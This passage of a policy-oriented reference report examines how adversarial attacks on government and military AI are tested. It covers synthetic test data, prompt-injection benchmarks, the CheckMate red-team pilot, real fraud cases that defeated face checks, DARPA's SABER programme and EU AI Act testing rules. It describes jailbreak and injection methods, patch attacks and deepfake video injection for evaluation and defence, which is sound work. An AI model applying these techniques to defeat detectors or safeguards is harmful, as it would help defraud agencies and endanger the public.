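An agency can layer several defences in case one fails. Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks. The probability that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, if their failures are independent, but it stays at 10 percent if they all miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that every layer misses. Nasr and colleagues got past language models and their detectors, even when several detectors were combined, though they still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

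Extra layers also block more honest users. If three layers each wrongly block 3 percent of them, independently of one another, together they block 8.7 percent (1 − 0.97³).

Layers are less likely to fail together if they depend on different things. A malicious sentence that gets past one text filter may also get past a second, but a program that controls an agent's actions doesn't have to interpret the sentence. Suppose a benefits assistant may send messages only to the claimant's registered address. A simple program can check each address and block messages to any other, whatever instructions a fraudster has hidden in a tenancy agreement. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of control can be exact, provided the program can observe and block every action and the agency can list the forbidden ones. The address check wouldn't prevent the assistant from sending the claimant false advice.

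An applicant would also find it hard to defeat both DWP's model and its random referrals, because lowering his score doesn't lower his chance of random selection. But the employee who reads the claim may be fooled by the same forged payslip that misled the model. To find out how often this happens, a tester would have to attack the model and the employee together, and count how many of the claims that got past the model also got past the employee.

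## What do synthetic test data leave out?

A tester who wants to attack a fraud model and an employee together needs many forged claims. Real forgeries are confidential and may be few, so testers often make synthetic ones. They then know which claims are forged, and they can change one condition, such as the light in a picture, while keeping the others fixed. But a synthetic test can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is.

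### How testers make synthetic data

A tester makes synthetic records by training a program called a generator on real ones and having it produce new rows. One of the simpler generators, the Gaussian copula, learns the spread of values in each column and how each pair of columns varies together, then draws rows that match. A benefits office could give researchers 100,000 synthetic claims without releasing anyone's real file, and could generate more fraudulent claims than it has ever caught. Synthetic data don't guarantee privacy, though. For network traffic, *A Comprehensive Survey on Network Traffic Synthesis* (2025) warns that a generator that fits real data too closely creates a privacy risk, while one that generalises too much loses the features that made the data useful.

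Rendered scenes come from a graphics program that draws pictures of a three-dimensional model. The program can add fog or darkness, and it has the position of every object, so nobody needs to label the pictures. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes patch attacks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. To show a patch as it would appear on a car's camera, the researchers calculated its size and angle in each picture, adjusted its colours to the simulated light and blurred it.

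Language models can write test prompts in bulk. SAIF, the method Lee and colleagues propose for the public sector, has four stages. The tester picks a specific risk such as identity theft, designs a scenario, applies a jailbreak such as telling the model not to refuse, and varies the type of prompt, for example by giving the model a role to play. Ten options at each stage would yield 10,000 prompts.

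A tester can also keep real data and insert only the attack and its label. The tester might paste an orange square into aerial photographs, as in the backdoor example, or alter a few fields of a real fraudulent claim. The rest of the data is then real, but the attack may not be realistic.

### Patches on road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) measured how much realism matters in tests of patches that make a detector miss or misread a road sign. Earlier tests often pasted a patch onto a drawing of a sign and placed the drawing on a photograph. REAP instead uses 14,651 real signs in street photographs. The researchers estimated each sign's angle to the camera and the light falling on it, then adjusted the patch to match.

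The attacks looked much more dangerous on drawn signs than on real ones. With a patch 10 inches square, attacks on three ordinary detectors succeeded on 57 to 89 percent of the drawn signs that the detectors recognised without a patch, but on only 28 to 39 percent of the real ones. For detectors with adversarial training, the rates were 23 to 73 percent on drawn signs and 0.1 to 13 percent on real ones. Lighting explained much of the difference. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points for one detector and 14 for another.

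The types of sign that were easiest to attack as drawings weren't reliably the easiest to attack in photographs, so tests on drawings couldn't show which signs most needed protection. Correcting for a constant exaggeration wouldn't fix this difference in ranking.

REAP's low success rates come from attacks that used the same patch on every sign of a given type. When the researchers designed a separate patch for each sign, success against one adversarially trained detector rose from 5.1 to 16.0 percent. To check their method, they also photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and compared the photographs with their renderings. This tested whether the rendered patches looked realistic, but not whether a model would react to them as it would to printed ones.

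In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested the model's reaction directly. They stuck printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed the objects from many positions. They then made two synthetic versions of each photograph from the same camera position. For one, they adjusted the shape of a flat patch to match the angle and pasted it onto the picture. For the other, they built the patch into a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene made from photographs. The table gives the attack success rate against an image classifier.

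| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs (%) | Pasted patch (%) | Reconstructed scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
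| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Results from the pasted patch were off by only 6.5 points overall, because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Close up and at a steep angle, they predicted success in 60 percent of cases, but the real patch almost never worked. From more than three metres away, they made the attack look weaker than it was.

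The overall rate with the reconstruction was within a point of the real one, but beyond three metres the reconstruction overstated the attack's effect by 15 to 17 points, a larger error than with the pasted patch at that range. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. They therefore based their later conclusions on shorter distances, where the two rates agreed.

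Printing also adds errors. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that even an industrial printer costing about $35,000 didn't reproduce a patch's digital colours accurately. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports high success rates for its own patches after printing and in real scenes.

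Fully rendered scenes can also make a model perform worse before any attack. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that two widely used detectors did worse on CARLA's images because they differ from real images. A tester who doesn't measure that loss separately may attribute it to the patch.

### Fraud without the fraudsters' habits

A synthetic claim can look plausible on its own while the file as a whole lacks the patterns that give fraud away. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, compared four generators on public data about online purchases. One test looked at shared devices, since members of a fraud ring often use the same phone or computer. Sajja scored each generator with a ratio:

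difference between synthetic and real data / difference between two random halves of the real data

A score of 1 means the synthetic data are as close to the real data as another real sample would be. Three generators that create each row separately scored between 82 and 100 and gave almost every device a single user. The fourth, TabularARGN, scored 17.

The invented fraud score, for example, gives its largest weight to *c*, the number of claims that share a bank account. If a generator handles accounts the way these three handled devices, *c* will be low for nearly every synthetic claim, honest or not. The model will then miss frauds in the test that it would catch in service, so the test will understate how well it detects fraud.

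Sajja also found that synthetic fraud lacked the rapid bursts of purchases typical of stolen cards. Synthetic fraud triggered a rule that flags more than three purchases in an hour much less often than real fraud did. This result depends partly on the design of the test, because the generators didn't produce card numbers and Sajja assigned the synthetic purchases to made-up cards at random. Sajja considers this generous to the generators, because the number of purchases per card was realistic. But shuffling real purchases among cards would break up most bursts too. The result for shared devices is stronger evidence, because the generators produced the device numbers themselves.

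Synthetic data can leave out rare cases altogether. Fraud made up 3.5 percent of the real purchases in one data set, but only about 0.03 percent of those that a generator called TVAE produced with its ordinary settings. In a file of 472,432 purchases, that would leave about 140 frauds instead of 16,500. Sajja fixed this by specifying how many frauds to generate. An agency can find such a shortage by counting the frauds, but it can't tell from the total whether one unusual type of fraud is missing.

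Even a perfect generator would only reproduce the fraud the agency knows about. Claims that fooled the agency are recorded as honest, and the generator learns from those records. Synthetic fraudsters also don't adapt. They keep using a shared account that gets them caught, when a real fraudster would open a new one.

### Altered attacks and new attacks

Some testers slightly alter known attacks and use the altered versions as a substitute for attacks that nobody has seen yet. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, planned to do this with network intrusions and included a few truly unfamiliar attacks only as a check. The altered attacks were a poor substitute, so the study's focus changed to explaining why.

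Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of a public benchmark, CIC-IDS2017, and set each to raise false alarms on about 1 percent of harmless connections. In the first test, Zaro altered known attacks by changing only features an attacker can control, such as packet size and timing. The detectors still caught between 90.9 and 99.7 percent of the altered attacks under the strongest alteration within plausible limits. In the second test, Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data, such as all port scans, retrained the detectors, and measured what share of that family they caught. The average over six families was 76.2 percent for the best detector and 40.2, 25.8 and 22.8 percent for the others.

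An altered port scan still resembles the port scans in the training data, but an unfamiliar kind of attack may look nothing like them. The gap between the two tests was 24 to 72 percentage points, depending on the detector, and 16 to 68 points on a second benchmark. Removing a whole family of attacks from the training data is a severe test, since a new attack in real use may have more in common with known ones. Still, a supplier that reports only the results on altered attacks could make a detector seem ready for attacks that it would mostly miss.

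Synthetic traffic can also make a detector look too weak. *Adversarial Debiasing of Machine Learning Models for Enhanced Network Security* (2026) describes a detector trained on real traffic that classified only 50 percent of synthetic traffic correctly. The study attributes this mainly to the detector's bias towards real data, and also mentions that synthetic traffic is often cleaner. But agencies need to protect real traffic, and a low score on synthetic traffic may reflect the generator's faults more than the detector's. An agency that relied on such a score might replace a detector that works.

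### Clues that give an attack away

Suppose an agency tests a model on real honest claims mixed with synthetic fraudulent ones, and the generator always rounds rents to whole pounds. A model trained on a similar mixture could get a perfect score by checking whether the rent includes pence. Such accidental clues are called artefacts, and they aren't always this easy to spot. Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability*, showed that a program can learn to recognise synthetic tables even when their columns differ from those it was trained on.

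Attack prompts have the same problem, whoever writes them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used 18 data sets to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal values. The usual test, on new prompts from the same data sets, gave an AUC (the ranking score used in TrojAI) 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than a test on a data set left out of training. Between 28 and 44 percent of the most influential features were shortcuts that depended on the data set.

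*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, shows how such shortcuts can arise. Part of it combines harmless texts from existing collections with injections written by one language model, GPT-4o-mini. A detector trained on a similar mixture might learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style rather than injections. In another part, the testers changed only the format of prompts, for example by wrapping them in the kind of code that software tools return. This mainly increased false alarms on harmless prompts, because the detectors had learned to associate certain formats with attacks.

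### The CheckMate pilot

CheckMate is a volunteer-run service in Singapore that checks suspicious messages for the public over WhatsApp. It isn't a government service, but its testers, like government agencies, needed many realistic attacks on one particular application. CheckMate's language-model agent can search the web and scan links before it gives a verdict. A scammer would want to change a message just enough for the agent to call it legitimate.

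Advai, a British testing company, attacked CheckMate in a 2025 pilot that AI Verify Foundation describes in a case study. The testers started with 450 ready-made prompts, 400 of them from two public benchmarks. Experts then wrote 386 prompts of their own to find ways CheckMate could fail. Finally, a language model used the experts' prompts as patterns for 380 new ones, keeping features such as tone and format but varying the content. The testers sent these in 1,112 queries to estimate how often each known failure occurred.

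The ready-made benchmarks were not a strong indicator of CheckMate's overall robustness because they didn't reflect its own instructions and review steps, which made it resistant to many attacks. Human work was also hard to avoid. Advai spent 115 hours on human evaluation and 16 hours building the system that generated prompts.

Expanding the experts' prompts made the estimates more precise, but only for the kinds of failure that the experts had already found. Many of the 380 new prompts may also share the same trick, so they can't be counted as independent attacks. A successful scam has to fool the recipient as well as the agent, and a test of the agent alone can't measure whether it would. The case study gives no attack success rates, so it is more useful as a description of a method than as evidence of how robust CheckMate is.

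### Making a synthetic test more informative

An agency can compare the synthetic data with real cases that neither the generator nor the model has seen. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of 500 unseen real frauds but only 60 percent of the synthetic ones. The synthetic frauds are then harder to detect than the known real ones, and the agency should find out why before using them to measure the effect of an attack. It can also train a program to tell real records from synthetic ones. If the program does this easily, the agency will find artefacts of the synthetic data in the fields the program relies on.

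The real sample should be recent and come from the service that will use the model. *ConCap* (2025) warns that a detector that works on one network may fail on another because networks vary so much. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) used real internet traffic from 2011, 2016 and 2021, and found that detectors based on decision trees became much less accurate over time.

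People who know the service should check whether an attacker could carry out the successful attacks. Some impossible records break a simple rule. In network records, for example, the number of packets limits the possible number of bytes per packet (*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2026). Others take experience to recognise, such as a tenancy agreement that no local landlord would issue. If an attack succeeds on 40 percent of claims and a caseworker rejects 30 of 100 randomly chosen successes as impossible, the estimated success rate falls to about 28 percent of claims. The tester should then add the caseworker's objections to the attack as rules and run it again, which may find more valid attacks, as it did with the Lending Club loans.

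Test attacks should be written by people who did not build the defence. Patil's defence layers for government chatbots did much better against Patil's own attacks than against similar ones from a public benchmark. If a language model helped to write the defence's training examples, the attackers should use a different model. They should also adapt their attacks to the defence.

Finally, the tester should report results for each type of attack, with the number of cases, and include some types that the defence's developers never saw. Results for types with few cases need particular care. Zaro's benchmark had 32 web attacks in its test set, so each one counted for about 3 percentage points of the score for that type. Zaro excluded two other families because they had only 36 and 11 examples. An agency worried about an attack that rare would have to stage its own examples on a test network or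 go without a score for it.

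## How well do test results predict attacks on systems in use?

Little public evidence connects a model's robustness score in tests with what will happen to an agency's service in use. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, summarise a 2022 workshop of experts from industry, government and universities. They write that many of the attacks researchers study are still confined to the laboratory, and that weaknesses in deployed systems are not fully understood. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the same problem applies to military systems. It says researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks where they controlled all the data and could see inside the model, so their findings didn't necessarily show how well the attacks would work in real operations.

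Some differences between a test and a service make attacks on the service harder than the test suggests, and others make them easier.

### What changes between a test and a service

Most attackers know less about the model than a white-box tester does, which makes the model itself harder to attack. A claimant, for example, sees only whether a claim is paid or refused, not the model's gradients. But attackers may be able to reach parts of the system that the test left out. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight ways to attack a military AI system: altering the surroundings so that the system collects bad training data, interfering with a sensor, interfering with the link that carries the sensor's data, breaking into the database, changing the model, degrading its inputs during use, querying it to extract information, and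 using a patch or a backdoor trigger. A benchmark of printed patches covers only part of the last one.

According to *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023), earlier studies of face checks in phone apps examined whether the models were robust but paid little attention to the procedure that connects the phone to the server.

Incentives also differ, since a tester wants to find out whether an attack can work and a fraudster wants to profit from it. Suppose a fraudster spends £5,000 developing an attack, each altered claim costs him £20 to submit, and each success brings in £500. If 10 percent of his claims succeed, he gains an average of £30 per claim and recovers the £5,000 after about 167 claims. If 2 percent succeed, he loses an average of £10 per claim and has no reason to continue. A test that only checks whether the defence can be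 broken would give the same result in both cases. If each claim cost him £1 instead of £20, even the attack with a 2 percent success rate would earn an average of £9 per claim.

Sensors usually make attacks harder, because a camera loses small changes to a picture. Whether extra sensors help depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a robot vehicle stops whenever its camera or its thermal sensor reports an obstacle, and an attacker can fool the camera 60 percent of the time and the thermal sensor 20 percent of the time, independently. To make the vehicle hit a real obstacle, the attacker has to hide it from both sensors, which works 12 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.2). Making the vehicle stop when nothing is there takes only one false report, which works 68 percent of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) if the attacker can produce false reports at the same rates.

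Other controls also tend to make attacks harder. A claim that fools the fraud model may still fail because the bank account isn't in the claimant's name, even though it would count as a successful attack in a test of the model alone. This benefit disappears if the control depends on the model. For example, if an agency skips document checks for claims the model rates as low-risk, an attacker who fools the model also avoids those checks.

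Human review has a similar limit, because reviewers can correct only the cases they see. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA trial in which four ground vehicles moved and detected targets on their own, but a person had to approve any engagement. That person could reject a false target, but the approval step alone would not reveal a target that the vehicles missed. Similarly, a benefits employee who reviews only the claims a model refers would not see a fraudulent claim that the model failed to refer.

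An attacker who has spent weeks working out a model's decision boundary may have to start again after the agency retrains the model. Musser and colleagues point out that defences may not carry over between versions either, so an update can also make a test result out of date. A test result can go out of date without an update too, if honest claims start to look different from those in the test. Repairing a weakness may require expensive retraining, so the workshop report expects some organisations to keep using systems with known weaknesses, which gives attackers more time.

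### The face check at a Chinese tax authority

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. One entry describes fraudsters who attacked the facial recognition check that controlled access to a local tax system in Shanghai.

The fraudsters bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, presumably to pass a liveness check. According to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS record, a virtual camera app then fed the videos to the face-recognition service, which accepted them and let the fraudsters into the tax system as the people in the photographs.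 The scheme began in 2018 and used a shell company to invoice supposed clients, according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities.

The size of the loss is uncertain. MITRE (2023) refers to "losses of over $77 million", and Biometric Update reports that two people allegedly made 500 million yuan, or US$76.2 million, in less than two years. But the South China Morning Post gives US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. The tax lost on a false invoice is normally a fraction of the invoiced amount, so the invoice total is a poor estimate of what the state lost.

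Yuan (2021) reports on what appears to be the same case, from a briefing by prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district. The people who made the videos helped the invoice fraudsters get past the government's check, and used the same method to help others defeat apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. The video makers were prosecuted for offences involving personal information. The invoice fraudsters therefore didn't need technical skill, because specialists could carry out that part of the attack.

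A benchmark that limits attackers to small pixel changes wouldn't have covered this attack, since the whole video was fake. NIST's 2023 test of liveness detectors wouldn't have either, because it left out injection attacks. Newer tests come closer to covering it. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* reports that identity checks are increasingly expected to meet CEN 18099, a European standard for testing them against injected images and video.

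The method is still a concern. According to a later ATLAS case study described in SecurityBrief, deepfake tools can now reproduce the movements that liveness checks require, and a virtual camera removes protections that depend on trusted hardware. The SecurityBrief article quotes iProov, which sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in the warning.

### False licences at ID.me

The wig case from the start of this reference involved a different weakness. Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey collected stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, then used them with photographs of himself in wigs to obtain fake driving licences. He uploaded the licences to ID.me with a selfie, and the software matched his face to the photograph on the licence. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, dozens of at least 180 fraudulent claims were approved, and he received at least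 $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

Earlier reported amounts were smaller. The Daily Beast reported $900,000 from California while he was in custody, and prosecutors elsewhere alleged a $2.5 million scheme. He was sentenced to six years and nine months in prison, a term that also covered a related fraud, according to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California.

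The attack succeeded because the service accepted a forged licence. The face matcher apparently worked correctly, since the selfie and the licence showed the same man, so even a perfect score on a face-matching benchmark would not have prevented it. A relevant test would submit forged licences with real people's details and count how many got through the whole process. NIST includes this threat in its guidance on identity checks, with a fake driving licence as the example of falsified evidence.

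A separate control might have caught Jaklitsch. ID.me says it checks once, at enrolment, whether a single attacker is registering several identities. The company defends this check by citing his case, in which he had used stolen data to register more than 300 devices and phone numbers in other people's names. A wig is more useful against this kind of check than against the comparison with his own licence, where he needs to look like himself. Testers should therefore include people who try to enrol several times with a different appearance. NIST found this type of attack, called concealment, harder to detect than impersonation in its liveness tests.

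The case also shows why a fairly low attack success rate may still be too high. If ID.me and the benefits agency had together stopped 80 percent of the 180 claims, the remaining 36 could still have cost $3.4 million. That averages about $19,000 for every claim he submitted, including the failures, so a fraudster could profit even if most claims were refused.

### Do real attackers calculate gradients?

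*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) argues that attackers use simple methods because these need few resources and work well enough, so researchers who concentrate on optimised attacks are preparing for the wrong opponent. Both cases support the claim in the paper's title. The London benefit gang's forged documents and the cropped and blurred images that evaded a phishing detector also fit the argument. If most attackers use such methods, an agency might gain more from checking payslips with employers than from raising its model's robust accuracy by five points.

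The evidence is weaker than it looks, because most known cases are ones where the attacker was caught. If a fraudster calculates a change that makes a false claim resemble an honest one, the agency may pay it and never investigate. Forged licences and repeated applications leave more obvious traces. By 2023, Musser and colleagues had also found some evidence of attackers outside research exploiting weaknesses in deep-learning systems.

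Attackers can benefit from optimisation without understanding it. The Shanghai invoice fraudsters relied on specialists, and a program such as PAIR can search for a jailbreak for a few cents. Cost was one of the main reasons to expect attackers to use simple methods instead, so cheaper tools weaken that argument, particularly for chatbots.

The argument is weakest for states. Participants in the 2022 workshop suspected that attacks would be most common where private hackers could make money or a state could gain a strategic advantage. A state can employ specialists for years, steal a model, or capture a drone and study it with white-box access. It may also care more about one attack working at a chosen moment than about the average return on thousands of attempts. Such an attacker has good reason to calculate the attack in advance and hold it until it is needed.

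RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), published for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. Its analysis of five scenarios suggests that such attacks may favour the side on the offensive. Governments may also find it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, and harder still to identify the attacker, so one could blame a rival for a fault in its own software. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communication systems, an attack on one could accidentally affect the other and cause escalation.

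These scenarios are meant for exploring consequences, so they can't show how often states attack AI systems or how often those attacks would succeed. RAND concludes that even without a successful attack, the credibility of British defence can suffer if allies or adversaries believe that British military AI is vulnerable. A published robustness score could contribute to that belief even if nobody could reproduce the tested attack in the field. RAND also expects the spread of these techniques to help non-state groups, so capable attackers may not all be governments.

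### SABER

DARPA's SABER programme is intended to provide field measurements. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings, and the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group authorised to imitate an enemy's attacks, to test ground vehicles and drones that could be deployed within one to three years.

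In late 2023, Australian scientists had already simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles during a military trial in South Australia (Cooper, 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*). The article gives no success rates. The trial doesn't necessarily contradict DARPA, because jamming a vehicle's navigation signal can disable it without exploiting any weakness in its AI.

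SABER's red team may use hacking or electronic warfare, but only to affect the AI. For example, it might hack a camera to corrupt the images a model receives, or place a printed patch beside a track. Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the rest of the system (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

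The programme has two main exercises:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross terrain to a goal without a driver | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Planned sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation index | Camera and possibly thermal |
| Main measure | Average speed when driving autonomously | Share of missions completed |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the speed | Make missions fail |

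A patch that fools one camera may not be enough, because the red team has to deal with other sensors too, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. Each experiment lasts seven days or more, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The first experiment mainly establishes a baseline. The red team can then learn from each experiment and improve its attacks.

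DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows, giving it white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last apparently meaning almost none. If an attack stops a vehicle with white-box access but fails with hidden-box access, the difference would show how much the attack depends on stolen information. The experiments will also examine whether an attack's subtlety matters and measure how the attack affects the decisions of a human supervising the system.

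The programme's main score combines damage, time and cost:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is performance under attack divided by performance without attack, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *θ* add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h without attack and 8 km/h under attack, so *P* is 0.4. If *T* is 0.6, *C* is 0.4, and the weights are 0.5 for *P* and 0.25 each for *T* and *C*, then *R* is 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

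DARPA's goal for the fourth experiment is an *R* 40 percent above the baseline. In the example, the team could reach that goal without slowing the vehicle any further. If the team learned to produce the same attack more quickly and cheaply, with *T* at 0.15 and *C* at 0.3, *R* would rise to 3.2, or 44 percent above the baseline. That would be useful information about the attacker's costs, but a reader who saw only *R* might think the vehicle had become easier to stop.

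For the drone version, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the measure of performance under attack. Taken literally, this would make *R* fall as the attacks improved. The formula works if *P* uses the success rate under attack instead, which fits the slides' general definition.

As of late 2026, DARPA has published no results from SABER. The agency planned to begin in early November 2025 with four months of preparation, which would put the ground-vehicle exercise between March and November 2026 and the drone exercise after it. The work may be running later than planned. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

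Outsiders may never see the most useful figures. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance or higher, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. The programme does not cover improving the vehicles' defences, although the red team will share what it learns with their developers. If DARPA releases results, the speeds and mission success rates at each level of access would be more useful to other agencies than *R* alone.

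## What testing do governments require?

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that AI systems must withstand. Article 15, which contains this requirement, sets no pass rate and won't apply to any government system before December 2027.

### Which public systems does the Act cover?

Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some qualify because of their use, and Annex III lists these uses by area. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions biometrics, migration and access to essential services, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds law enforcement and the administration of justice. The list could therefore include a police face-matching system or a model that helps decide who gets a benefit. A chatbot that only answers questions about published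 guidance may fall outside it. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, and Legal 500 warns companies not to expect another extension if the technical standards are late.

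A system already in service on the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if nobody changes them, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until 2 August 2030. Under that deadline, a fraud model that an agency starts using in early 2027 could run for more than three years before Article 15 applies to it. Retraining complicates this, because new data can change which false claims a model misses without changing its design.

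### What does Article 15 say about attacks?

In machine learning, "robustness" usually includes resistance to attack. In Article 15, it means resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and attacks fall under cybersecurity. A robust accuracy score is therefore evidence about the cybersecurity duty rather than the robustness duty.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The attacks listed are tampering with training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. These include most of the attacks on predictive models in NIST's classification.

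It is less clear whether the duty covers every attacker. A claimant is allowed to fill in a benefits form, so a supplier might argue that one who adjusts his answers to avoid a fraud flag isn't an "unauthorised third party". The list of attacks supports the opposite reading, because it covers inputs designed to cause mistakes regardless of who sends them.

Article 15 also doesn't mention testing, which is covered by Article 9, on risk management. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. A provider is usually the company that developed the system, but it can also be an agency that built its own. The provider has to choose a threshold that suits the system's purpose, and the Act doesn't set a minimum.

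In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. examined how well the Act's provisions fit current research and found shortcomings. They aim partly to help develop the benchmarks and measurement methods that Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage. Until such methods exist, two suppliers can both claim an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity based on very different tests.

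### The missing standards

The EU leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Using one is voluntary, but a provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. NIST's classification of attacks is also voluntary guidance, but following it creates no such presumption in EU law.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). It covers providers' quality management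 under Article 17, so a supplier that follows it gains no presumption that its model resists attacks.

The standard covering attacks, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. It is meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. It has separate headings for poisoning tests, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests, red-team exercises and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", suggests that providers will have to repeat tests at certain points.

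The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria and is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. It is unclear from either phrase whether the criterion will be a number that applies to everyone or one that each provider chooses. The whole chapter on testing is about four pages long, which leaves little room for separate pass rates for fraud models, face checks and chatbots.

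If a particular technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers will be able to use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also states that its measures can't guarantee protection against all attacks.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the wording of Article 15, because it requires a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". A slightly altered claim would qualify, but the fake videos that fooled the tax system in Shanghai and the forged licences at ID.me were not small changes to genuine ones. A provider could run every test for small perturbations and miss both kinds of attack. The red-team exercises might catch them if the testers are free to go beyond the definition.

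CEN's project page *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a public consultation on the draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026, with a formal vote among the later stages. The vote may not happen, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up the AI standards that lets them skip it after a positive consultation. If they use the measure for prEN 18282, they would deal with any comments, including objections to the definition, in the second edition.

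The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has also criticised the process. In late November, she called for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Who sees the results?

Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, so a provider can't leave out resistance to attack. But neither article prescribes how to measure it. A provider might report the result of a single weak attack, and the agency would have to ask which others it tried. The draft standard may help, since it includes headings for documenting tests and for instructions for use.

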